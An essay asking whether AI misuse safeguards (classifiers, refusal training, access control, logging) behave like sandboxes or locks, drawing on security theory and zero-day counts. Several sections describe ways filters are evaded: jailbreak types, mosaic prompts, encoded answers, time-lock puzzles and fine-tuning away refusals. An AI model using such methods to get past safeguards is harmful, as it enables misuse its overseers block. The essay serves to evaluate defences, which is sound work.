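# Are safeguards around dangerous AI capabilities more like sandboxes or locks?

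## What the safeguards are and what they surround

Safeguards around dangerous AI capabilities are measures that keep users from getting certain kinds of help that an AI model is able to give. These models are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the strongest of them have dangerous skills. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 and, in its *Safety overview* (2026), put the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Security engineers and doctors have good uses for such skills, so the companies sell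 access to the models and put barriers between customers and the dangerous capabilities.

AI safeguards have only a short public record, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust them. Sandboxes, which software engineers use to confine programs they do not trust, and ordinary locks have much longer records. The two lead to different expectations about failure, so it matters which one an AI safeguard resembles. That comparison makes sense only once the reader knows what the safeguards consist of.

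### Where the ability sits

A language model consists of an enormous file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's text to produce an answer. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The model's abilities come from the resulting weights. Developers don't write knowledge of chemistry into the file as a separate section, so they can't simply delete it. Repairing a flaw in a program also requires much of the same knowledge and skill as exploiting one.

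Developers have tried to remove dangerous abilities from models. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes the main methods and their limits. Developers can filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but texts that teach a model about pathogens also teach it about vaccines, and a model may piece together a dangerous skill from harmless sources. Developers can also train a finished model to "unlearn" a subject, but a little further training on a small dataset may bring the subject back. Even when a model lacks the knowledge, a user can sometimes supply it along with the question. According to the Forum, developers therefore rely more on measures they apply once the model is in use.

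A wrapper safeguard limits what users can get from a model without removing the ability from it. The capable core is the underlying model, which still has the dangerous ability when the safeguards are off. Anthropic's price list shows this split. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

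Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, belongs with the wrappers rather than with removal, even though it changes the model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum found that current safety training alters surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities intact. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can quickly undo that training.

All of this applies only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and then account checks, classifiers and logs run only if the person who downloaded the weights chooses to run them.

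### One request, from account to archive

Suppose a programmer pastes a code file into Claude Fable 5.1 and asks for help fixing a bug that keeps crashing the program. The request is harmless, but debugging is close enough to hacking that every part of the deployment has something to check.

The company's servers first check the customer's account. Ordinary customers get the full set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, that give approved professionals looser restrictions in their own field. The account check should stop one person from opening many accounts. It should also stop outsiders from using the privileges of approved customers, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers hold customers with enhanced access to good security practices of their own. A stolen account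 with looser restrictions would spare an attacker much of the work of getting past the other layers.

The next safeguard is the input classifier. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Fable's classifiers run on every request, and according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and stored memory as well as the latest message. The programmer's pasted file may therefore trigger a block even if the question is innocent. Engineers can build a classifier by prompting a general language model to label texts as harmful or harmless, by training a model specially for the job, or by attaching a probe, a simple statistical test on the numbers that the main model computes while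 it works. Probes need the least computation and add hardly any delay, but they usually need retraining for each new version of the model and may generalise poorly to unfamiliar cases.

If the classifier lets the request through, the main model starts work, and its refusal training takes effect. In that training, the developer shows the model examples of requests declined and requests answered, then rewards the answers that human or AI judges prefer. The model learns a habit of declining certain requests, so it may refuse one in which the classifier found nothing wrong. A refusal by the model and a block by the classifier can look alike to the customer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains that both come back to the customer's software as a "refusal", and that a separate label shows which classifier fired.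 Anyone who counts refusals to judge a safeguard needs that label to tell whether the classifier or the model declined the request.

An output classifier then checks the answer while the model is still writing it. It can judge what the model has produced, which the input check could only predict from the question. A block halfway through an answer stops the rest, but the user keeps the text already sent. Bricken and colleagues note that in Anthropic's fallback system, the replacement model continues from that partial answer.

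The system passes a blocked request to a less capable model, called the fallback, instead of refusing it. For Fable 5.1, the fallback is Claude Opus 4.8 for requests about attack techniques and Claude Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. The programmer sees a notice, the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the programmer switches back. Companies that build their own software on Claude have to turn the feature on, or they get a bare refusal. Opus has safeguards of its own and may block the request again. A mistaken block does much less harm when the customer still gets an answer, so the developer can use a stricter classifier. The switch protects only to the extent that Opus is less able to help an attacker.

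A person probing the filter can also learn from a visible block that the last attempt failed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any output. It now charges for them in biology and two other categories, which it says is "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Such blocks are still free in cybersecurity, so the programmer with the crashing program pays nothing for a mistaken one.

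The last safeguard is logging. Stored records let the developer look afterwards for a project that someone has spread over many conversations, which a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss. With the June launch, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes only, and to record every time an employee looked at it. Business customers disliked this. With Fable 5.1, the company announced a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where the customer does any human review by default. Until that system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the model with no retention at all, so later review was largely absent for them.

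People also review material at this stage. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, for example, authorised employees look at material that the automatic filters flagged but could not settle. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them harder to exploit than automated systems, at least in the near term. Their findings can lead to a closed session or, in severe cases, a report to the police.

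OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives a similar list: model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

### Jailbreaks and false alarms

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are clever, but others are simple. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions requests typed with unusual capitalization. For a harmless example, imagine a supermarket whose cooking assistant is restricted to recipes. A customer gets it to explain football's offside rule in full by framing the question as one about what to serve during the match. If the trick works only for football, it is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak gives access to a wide range of blocked behaviour, such as a wording that gets the assistant to discuss football, tax returns and the French Revolution.

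There is no natural measure of how wide a jailbreak is, so testers have to set one. In a test that it reported in 2025, Anthropic drew up ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it obtained detailed answers to all ten. A jailbreak that obtained nine would have failed this standard, though nine might be enough for somebody with bad intentions. On the company's later draft scale for grading jailbreaks, a technique scores higher for breadth the more distinct tasks it works on, and scores zero if it works on only a single software flaw. This scale seems more useful for estimating harm, because a nearly universal jailbreak still counts.

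Classifiers also make the opposite error, a false positive, when they block a harmless request. Anthropic's example is that a classifier should block a recipe for mustard gas but allow a recipe for mustard. A developer can miss fewer harmful requests by moving the threshold so that the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that this margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because many of them get only as far as the margin and release something the classifier was set to block but nothing the developer was really worried about. A count of successful jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone has checked what each one released.

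Developers pay for red-teaming to find these errors before outsiders do. Red-teamers are authorised to try to defeat a safeguard so that developers can measure and improve it. They may be employees, hired specialists, or members of the public who collect a reward for each success. Even so, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Buyers and regulators should therefore ask how often a safeguard fails and what happens when it does, since developers do not promise that it will hold.

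### A browser tab and a safe

A sandbox is a software boundary that limits what a program can reach, even if an attacker takes over the program. A browser tab is a common example. Almost every web page includes code written by strangers, and the browser runs it immediately without checking who wrote it. The browser can do this because the code runs in a compartment with very few rights. To get a file from the disk or a picture from the camera, the code must send a request to a more trusted part of the browser, which can deny it. The designers assume that any code in the tab may be hostile, so they focus on containing it.

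A sandbox escape is a break that lets code inside a sandbox act outside it. The worst flaws are those that attackers find before defenders do. Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a fix was publicly available, because defenders had zero days to prepare.

AI companies also use sandboxes in this literal sense. They run a model in a closed environment with limited network access and few file permissions, so that it can do little harm if it misbehaves. OpenAI does this with models during research. Whether the safeguards described above also behave like a sandbox is a separate question, because they restrict a user's access to an ability rather than a model's access to the computers around it.

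A lock delays a person who lacks the key. Jewels in a jeweller's safe are as valuable as they were on the counter, and the owner, who has the combination, can reach them in seconds. A burglar can get in too, but needs tools, skill and above all time. The safe delays the burglar by some minutes, and the owner relies on an alarm, and on somebody answering it, within that time. The same safe is a much poorer barrier in a house that nobody visits for a month.

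An engineer treats a hole in a sandbox as a defect, repairs it and sends the repair to every user, while a locksmith assumes that a good enough burglar will succeed and asks how long it will take. Failures can also differ in scale, since drilling through one safe opens only that safe, whereas a flaw in a browser may work against every copy that users have not yet updated. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a wrapper safeguard needs to know how often it will fail, how much one failure opens, and how fast the developer can repair it.

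## Deciding what kind of barrier a safeguard is

The way a developer builds a safeguard gives some idea of how it will fail, even before anyone attacks it. Five questions bring most of this out:

1. Can the developer state the forbidden thing exactly?
2. Does every attempt pass the check?
3. Is the check separate from the thing it guards?
4. Does one break work everywhere?
5. Can the attacker take the guarded thing home?

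Questions 1 to 3 come from the theory of computer security, and the answer to each is yes for a well-built sandbox. Questions 4 and 5 are about damage, and they apply to a safe as much as to a program. For example, a burglar who takes a safe to a workshop can drill for a week without worrying about an alarm.

### A check that engineers can trust

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and encrypted lines kept outsiders away, but they could not stop someone with a valid login from trying to read files above his clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a remedy proposed by a panel of specialists, who called such a person a "malicious user". A customer who pays for an AI model and then tries to get forbidden help from it is similar, because he also has authorized access.

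The remedy was the reference monitor, a part of the system that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a grid with users down the side, files along the top, and "read", "write" or nothing in each square. The panel required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it on every attempt, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

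Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system of the time, to show what goes wrong otherwise. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory. But the operating system handled tasks such as reading from a disk on the program's behalf, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system counts as the monitor in those cases, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to check completely.

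The size requirement matters because engineers can't get the same confidence from attack tests. Anderson thought little of "tiger teams", the red-teamers of the time. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security remains unknown because the result depends so heavily on the team's skill. No known team had failed. Likewise, an AI developer's report that red-teamers found nothing means little without knowing who tried and for how long.

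*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access, and "economy of mechanism" means that the design is small and simple. Another principle is that a system should list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because an error in a list of permissions usually shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. AI classifiers on a general assistant work from prohibitions because nobody can list every good question in advance.

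Making every attempt go through the check is also harder than it looks. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't send the data to the program's owner. The customer can forbid the program to write files or send messages, but the program might still encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to receive. It might also vary its load on the machine, so that another program can read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson thought that engineers would have to list and block every such channel, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. It would be easier to limit how much each channel carries, if the customer could accept some leakage.

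In an AI deployment, the most important channel is the response the customer pays for. Lampson estimated that a bill in a fixed format could carry a few bits of information, or tens of bits, while a chatbot's response may run to thousands of words. The developer can easily route every response through a classifier, so the answer to question 2 may be yes, but somebody still has to determine what the response contains.

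### Rules about actions and rules about meaning

A sandboxed program asks for a file by making a system call to the operating system, and each call has a type and a target. An engineer can therefore write the rule "programs in this compartment may not open files" and check it with a simple comparison. A rule such as "don't help anyone attack a computer" is harder to check, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge.

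*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a rule against programs that do something harmful when run is not. For example, a program that carries out a long calculation and then deletes your photographs is harmful only if the calculation finishes. Determining whether a program will finish is known as the halting problem, and it was proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

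A monitor that watches the program run can stop it when it attempts to delete the photographs, so the monitor doesn't need to predict anything. Amer and colleagues showed that such a monitor can be exact if engineers have listed the harmful actions and the monitor observes every action and can stop it. Schneider had earlier shown, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, that this kind of monitor can enforce only rules against bad events that can be identified at a definite point in the run. Such a monitor can't control what a person does with a chatbot's answer next month, because the run will have ended long before.

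Some AI safeguards fall on the easier side of this line. When a model works as an agent, sending emails or running commands, the developer can forbid particular actions exactly. Even then, as Amer and colleagues point out, a harmful program may perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and cause harm through what it writes. So one product may have a real sandbox around the model's actions and a different kind of barrier around the information it gives people.

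### Why filters on meaning leak

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments that no filter on meaning can be complete. The arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

One argument about programs relies on Rice's theorem. It implies that no algorithm, and therefore no filter, can always determine whether an arbitrary program will behave in a permitted way. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't technically apply to real computers, which are finite.

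The argument about codes does cover answers of limited length. Suppose two friends have agreed that "the roses need watering" on a postcard means "the surprise party is on Friday". A censor who reads only the postcard can't tell which is meant. Any harmless text stands for a forbidden one under some code. If the reader might hold the key, a censor who wants to stop every forbidden message has to stop every harmless text too, so the censor must either forbid everything or permit everything.

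For this to work against an AI filter, the model must apply whatever code the user specifies without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues admitted that the models of 2023 often couldn't, though they expected models with tools for running programs to manage it. The filter must also judge the answer alone. This is a large assumption, because the user normally has to explain the code to the model, and an input classifier can read the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accepted that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that considers requests and answers together, but they argued that judging a request containing instructions for a computation raises the undecidability problem again.

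The third argument doesn't involve code. A homework assistant that refuses to write essays may still supply an opening paragraph in one conversation, some examples in another and a conclusion in a third. Each request is acceptable on its own, and the student joins the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues call such requests mosaic prompts. A filter that examines one conversation at a time can't detect the essay, however accurate it is. At the extreme, a model that could give only two answers might still pass on a forbidden text one bit at a time, much as Lampson's program might leak data through its bill.

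But the student has to know which pieces an essay needs and how to fit them together. Someone who knows that much about a dangerous project was probably some way along already. Glukhov and colleagues make this point themselves, and suggest judging the practical risk case by case. I think this makes mosaic prompts a worry mainly where the pieces are laborious for a competent person to produce, as in software, and less so where the secret is the plan itself. They proposed treating the matter as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, rather than continuing to look for a better filter.

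In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters using a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle. A sender can lock a message in the puzzle quickly, but nobody can open it without doing a certain amount of computation. If a filter has much less computing time than the model, a user can hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter does not. The researchers proved that such requests can be disguised so well that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish them from innocent ones.

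Their theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept. It also assumes that the filter is considerably faster than the model and cannot access the model's weights. The speed assumption fits normal practice, because developers want checks that add little cost or delay. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later version of the work, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta with about 12 billion weights, and notes that leading models are significantly larger.

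The theorem is limited because it shows that no fast filter can protect certain models, but not that this is true of every model. The proof constructs one such model, which opens the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues allowed in 2025 that their model might be contrived, but answered that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often turn up in real systems. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had looked like a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to take over 60 million dollars. In 2026 they added that an outside body may have to impose a filter without seeing inside the model, so the filter ought to work for any model. That seems a good argument against a regulator relying on outside filters alone, but it has less force against a developer, who needs a filter for only one model and can look inside it.

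Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result relies on a stronger assumption about harm, that neither the model nor the filter can work out whether an answer is harmful, because the harm appears only in the long run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the firm away from certain clients. They grant that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A plain recipe for mustard gas is closer to this easy case than the business plan is.

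These results also explain why separation, a strength in a reference monitor, has drawbacks in an AI filter. A monitor for system calls can be small and simple because it only compares a request with a list. A filter on meaning has to interpret text, so the better it gets, the more it resembles the large, unverifiable model behind it. If the filter is itself a language model, the text it examines may also influence its verdict. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) objects that external guards also have no view of what happens inside the model. The probes described earlier do have that view, but they are less independent of the model.

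### What the proofs leave out

Proving that something must get through a guard doesn't reveal how to find it. Amer and colleagues' theorem counts texts, and it sets no minimum on a guard's average error or on the effort an attack takes. They also show that, for any pattern of ordinary use, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and mistakenly blocks as small a share of permitted answers as one likes, but no general recipe produces such guards. Every real model stops at some maximum length, so its forbidden answers form a finite list and a perfect guard exists in principle, though perhaps only as an impractically large lookup table.

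Good average performance is not enough when attackers are looking for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attack gets a forbidden answer past the guard, and λ the least damage that such an answer does. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the guard handles all other uses. With invented figures, suppose that one use in a million is an attack, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs ten million dollars. The expected loss is then ten cents per use. Over a hundred million uses, that adds up to ten million dollars, from an expected hundred attacks and one success.

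The impossibility theorems don't give σ for a real product, or the hours and money an attacker needs to raise it, so these have to be measured in tests. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) measured the rate of harmful output from a range of models under filters with growing computing budgets. The rate fell as the budgets grew but levelled off above zero. The level at which it settles should matter more to a buyer than the proof that it can't be zero.

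*The Alignment Trap (2025)* argues that we should still worry about the worst case, because good average performance is little comfort when a single failure could be catastrophic, and more capable systems are better at finding rare failures. The paper is right about the stakes, and its argument also applies to misuse, since an attacker with a capable model can search for weaknesses faster than one without. This is a reason to use strong, well-equipped attackers when measuring how much effort an attack takes, but it doesn't show that the effort will be small.

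A locksmith judges a safe by its "work factor", the effort needed to break into it, but computer scientists have been wary of this measure. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it as a principle borrowed from physical security but thought it applied only imperfectly to computers, as Smith (2012) discusses in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. An attacker tends to get in through a flaw the designers missed, and nobody can estimate the effort needed to exploit a flaw that nobody has found. Work factor may suit AI filters better than it suits sandboxes if attackers get past the filters by persistence, but not if one lucky wording opens everything.

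### Antivirus software and its relatives

AI classifiers may resemble content filters more than they resemble sandboxes or locks. Antivirus software examines files, a spam filter examines mail, and a web application firewall examines requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. All of them judge material from people who are trying to get past them. The firewall is an especially close match because the website behind it may still have the flaw that the firewall shields, just as the capable core still has its dangerous ability.

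The theory is much the same too. Amer and colleagues cite as related work Cohen's proof that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. Businesses still run antivirus software. Glukhov and colleagues use malware detection as an example of how hard the problem is in practice, particularly when a program's author is trying to evade detection.

Antivirus software also shows that an exact rule may be of little use. A traditional scanner looks for byte patterns from known viruses, which is a decidable rule. But the computer's owner wants to stop harmful programs, and the patterns are only a stand-in for them. A virus's author can rewrite it to avoid the pattern and leave it just as harmful, so the vendor has to keep issuing new patterns. A list of forbidden words for a chatbot has the same defect. For question 1, then, the exact rule has to describe what the developer wants to prevent.

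The comparison is imperfect in three ways that affect how far each safeguard can be relied on. The first favours the AI developer: a virus writer can buy the antivirus product and test new versions against it in private, whereas somebody probing a hosted AI classifier has to send each attempt to the developer, who may keep a record and close the account. The second is that a website's owner can repair the flaw behind the firewall, but an AI developer can't remove a dangerous ability without also taking it from honest customers who pay for it. The third is that the operating system's limits on programs may still stop a virus that slips past the scanner, while there is no comparable barrier once a person has read a harmful answer.

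If AI classifiers behave like spam filters, we should expect them to always let some harmful content through and to need frequent updates, with no final fix. But we can't infer a failure rate from this comparison. The rate for spam would be a poor guide to attacks on a biology classifier, where the attacker may need to succeed only once.

### The questions applied

The table applies the five questions to four arrangements. The first three columns assume that the weights stay on the developer's servers. The last column assumes that anyone can download them, with whatever refusal training the developer gave the model.

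| | Refusal training | Classifiers | Access control | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the developer state the forbidden thing exactly?** | No. The model learns from examples. | No, except for fixed lists of words or patterns. | Yes, as a list of accounts and permissions. | No. Only the trained habit of refusing remains. |
| **Does every attempt pass the check?** | Every request reaches the model, but nothing guarantees that it will refuse. | Yes, if they run on all traffic, though a project may arrive in pieces. | Yes, if every route to the model requires a login. | No. Whoever holds the weights decides which checks run. |
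| **Is the check separate from what it guards?** | No. The same weights hold the habit and the ability. | Largely. Probes depend on the model's internal numbers. | Yes. Ordinary software does the checking. | No. Any refusals come from the downloaded model. |
| **Does one break work everywhere?** | Often, for users of the same model version. | Possibly, until the developer updates the classifier. | A stolen password opens one account, but a flaw in the login system may open many. | Yes. One person can remove the refusals and share the result. |
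| **Can the attacker take the guarded thing home?** | No, only the answers. | No, only the answers. | No, only what the account can obtain. | Yes, permanently. |

Open weights do worst on these questions, mostly because of the fifth. An attacker with a private copy can work on it for as long as necessary, and the developer can't watch or make the attacker install a repair. On a hosted service, a break that works for every customer is serious, but the developer can change the one system they all use. The answers to questions 4 and 5 therefore need to be read together.

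Access control looks most like a reference monitor. The rule is exact, the check is ordinary software, and engineers have decades of experience with it. This is possible because the check only has to settle an easier question, whether the account is on the list. Anderson noted that a reference monitor depends on other measures to positively identify every user at all times. A stolen password defeats that assumption. Access control also doesn't stop an approved biologist with bad intentions who, like the Air Force's malicious user, is properly identified, fully authorised, and free to ask for anything the looser restrictions allow.

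## Taking base rates from sandbox escapes

A base rate is how often an event happens in a given group over a given period, such as burglaries per thousand homes per year. Insurers can calculate one for burglaries because they know the number of homes and householders report break-ins. Anyone comparing AI safeguards with sandboxes would want a similar figure for sandbox escapes. Software companies publish many numbers that look like base rates for escapes, but most count something else, and using the wrong one can put an estimate off by a factor of a hundred.

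### Flaws, attacks and escapes

Google's Chrome browser has an unusually full public record of sandbox escapes. Chrome runs web pages in sandboxed processes called renderers. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a renderer can run his own code there, and that code may be able to read or change whatever is open in the tab, such as your email. To reach the rest of the computer, he generally needs to exploit another flaw, in something outside the renderer. Security engineers call this sequence of exploits an exploit chain.

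Engineers find far more flaws than attackers are known to use. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security bugs fixed in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced another 353 fixes in a single version that October. By early December, journalists had counted only eight Chrome zero-days in 2026. The surge in fixes came largely from AI tools that search the code, and it has little to do with how often attackers broke in.

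Someone can also build a working escape without attacking anyone. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW built a complete one for Chrome in six days in August 2026. Google rewarded the company for it.

Early in 2026, Google's engineers found a flaw in Chrome that would have let an attacker who had taken over a renderer get the rest of the browser to read files from the user's disk. The flaw had been there for more than 13 years, open to anyone who noticed it. Google does not report that anyone exploited it, so counting known attacks would not have revealed it. But people who refused to rely on Chrome until it had no such flaws could never have used it.

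### Counting zero-days

The Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a widely used yearly count of zero-days in all kinds of software. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* notes that some companies use "zero-day" more loosely, for any new flaw, exploited or not, so totals from different firms may not be comparable.

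That headline gives 75 for 2024, while Charrier and colleagues give 78. The figures differ because Google revises its totals for past years as investigators discover old attacks.

| Year | An earlier total from Google | A later total from Google |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 69 | 106 |
| **2023** | 97 | 100 |
| **2024** | 75 | 78 |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 later rose by 3 or 4 percent, which is harmless if the reader knows about it. The total for 2021 rose much more, from 69 in Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) to 106 in Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024). Between those reports, two Google teams that had tracked attacks separately began publishing together, which probably explains part of the increase. A trend assembled from several years' reports may therefore reflect a change in who was counting. The figure of 90 for 2025 has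 a year-end cutoff and will probably rise too.

Browser zero-days made up less than 10 percent of the 2025 total, or eight at most. Charrier and colleagues call this a marked decrease from 2021 and 2022 and think it suggests that browser hardening is working. Operating systems accounted for 39 zero-days, or 44 percent. Business products accounted for 43, about half of them in security and networking equipment. The browser share fell while the overall total stayed between 60 and 100 a year, so attackers may have moved to easier targets, which would leave the public as a whole no safer.

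### Which Chrome zero-days were escapes

Journalists count exploited zero-days in Chrome separately. Android Central's *Google says 97 zero-day vulnerabilities were exploited in 2023* gives eight for 2023, TechRadar's *Google releases emergency fix for yet another zero-day* gives ten for 2024, and The Hacker News (2025) lists eight for 2025. The 2026 count had reached seven by 9 September, according to *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (Paganini, 2026), and *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the eighth on 10 November. Chrome's update of 1 December contained 229 fixes, but *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) mentions no further attack. The yearly number has therefore hardly changed, even though Google now fixes many times more bugs than before.

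These tallies are rough. The Hacker News counts flaws that were only demonstrated along with those that attackers exploited. The 2024 count also includes flaws shown at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, as ThaiCERT notes in *Google Issues Emergency Patch for Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks*. Chrome's eight flaws for 2025 would account for all the browser flaws in Google's own review, leaving none for Safari or Firefox, so some flaws are probably classified differently in the two counts.

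Most of the 2026 flaws only let attackers run code inside the sandbox. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) describes the February flaw this way, as do Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* and Paganini for the two that Google fixed in September. Arni Hardarson, who discovered the November flaw in a 27-year-old software library, confirmed to an Australian magazine that the flaw couldn't take over a computer on its own. According to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* (2026), an attacker would generally have needed another flaw to leave the sandbox.

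The June flaw also did not let attackers out of the sandbox by itself, but Kovacs thought in *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* that they had probably combined it with a separate escape. If they did, that escape may be missing from every list.

According to Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026), an attacker could use the April flaw only after taking over a renderer. It therefore belonged to a later stage of an exploit chain. The flaw was in a graphics component, and Arntz says graphics is a common way out of the sandbox because Chrome's graphics process has more privileges than a renderer. The remaining two flaws, from March, were in a graphics library and in the engine that runs web pages' code. Paganini's list names these components, but that isn't enough to tell how far an attacker got.

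On these descriptions, five of the eight flaws were not escapes, one probably was an escape or part of one, and two are unclear. The number of escapes may be higher, because short official descriptions can leave out that a flaw was used to escape. For example, NVD's *CVE-2025-14174* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes improper access to memory through a web page and does not mention the sandbox. Charrier and colleagues, who had more information, list the same flaw among the 2025 sandbox escapes.

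### Where the 2025 escapes got out

Charrier and colleagues describe five browser sandbox escapes from 2025. Each went through a part of the underlying operating system or device, so none would have worked everywhere the browser runs.

| Where the boundary failed | Among Chrome's eight for 2025? |
|---|---|
| **Windows** | Yes |
| **Android's system for running apps** | No |
| **Graphics software for Qualcomm chips** | No |
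| **Graphics software for Mali chips** | Yes |
| **Apple's graphics system** | Yes |

Three of Chrome's eight zero-days were therefore escapes. Two more escapes are missing from Chrome's tally because the flaws behind them were in other companies' products or elsewhere in Google's. Counting escapes from that tally alone would miss two of the five.

Charrier and colleagues name three earlier escapes, one with an identifier from 2021 and two from 2023, that were instead generic to the browser sandbox. The change by 2025 fits the idea that Chrome's own boundary has become harder to break, so attackers go around it. The change also limits how many devices one escape can reach. An escape through a chip maker's graphics software works only on devices with that maker's chips, which may still include a great many phones but not every device running Chrome.

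Five escapes are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and the flaw that survived for 13 years was in Chrome itself. Attackers evidently didn't need that flaw in the cases that investigators caught in 2025, but it was in the sandbox developers' own code all year without their knowing.

"Escape" also covers different amounts of damage. The flaw in Qualcomm's graphics software let attackers take over Chrome's graphics process, which is less confined than a renderer but doesn't give control of the whole phone. In the attack that Google saw, they combined it with flaws in the renderer and in a driver, a part of the system that controls the hardware. Similarly, a company that runs an AI agent in a sandbox may write its own rules perfectly and still have to trust an operating system and drivers that other people wrote.

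### Sandboxes of other designs

Chrome's record comes from a design that runs untrusted code in its own process. The programming language Java used a different design. Its early selling point was that a web page could include a small program, called an applet, and run it safely. A component called the Security Manager decided what the applet could do. But the applet ran in the same process as Java's large standard library, and the checks were scattered through that library. Every part of the library that performed a sensitive operation had to check permissions correctly, so an error almost anywhere could let an applet escape. This design could not realistically meet the Air Force panel's requirement from the 1970s that the checking part be small enough to test completely.

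*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) collected 87 publicly available exploits and found that they relied on only nine kinds of weakness. This repetition suggests a problem with the sandbox's architecture, whereas careless programming alone might explain 87 unrelated failures. Repairing single flaws leaves the architecture in place.

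Java's developers eventually abandoned the Security Manager. Java 17 marked it for removal in 2021 (JEP 411), and Java 24 permanently disabled it in March 2025 (JEP 486). Break-ins were one reason, but browsers had also dropped applets, few people used the Security Manager on servers, and it took a lot of work to maintain. Still, its history is a reason not to assume that something is secure to any particular degree because it is called a sandbox.

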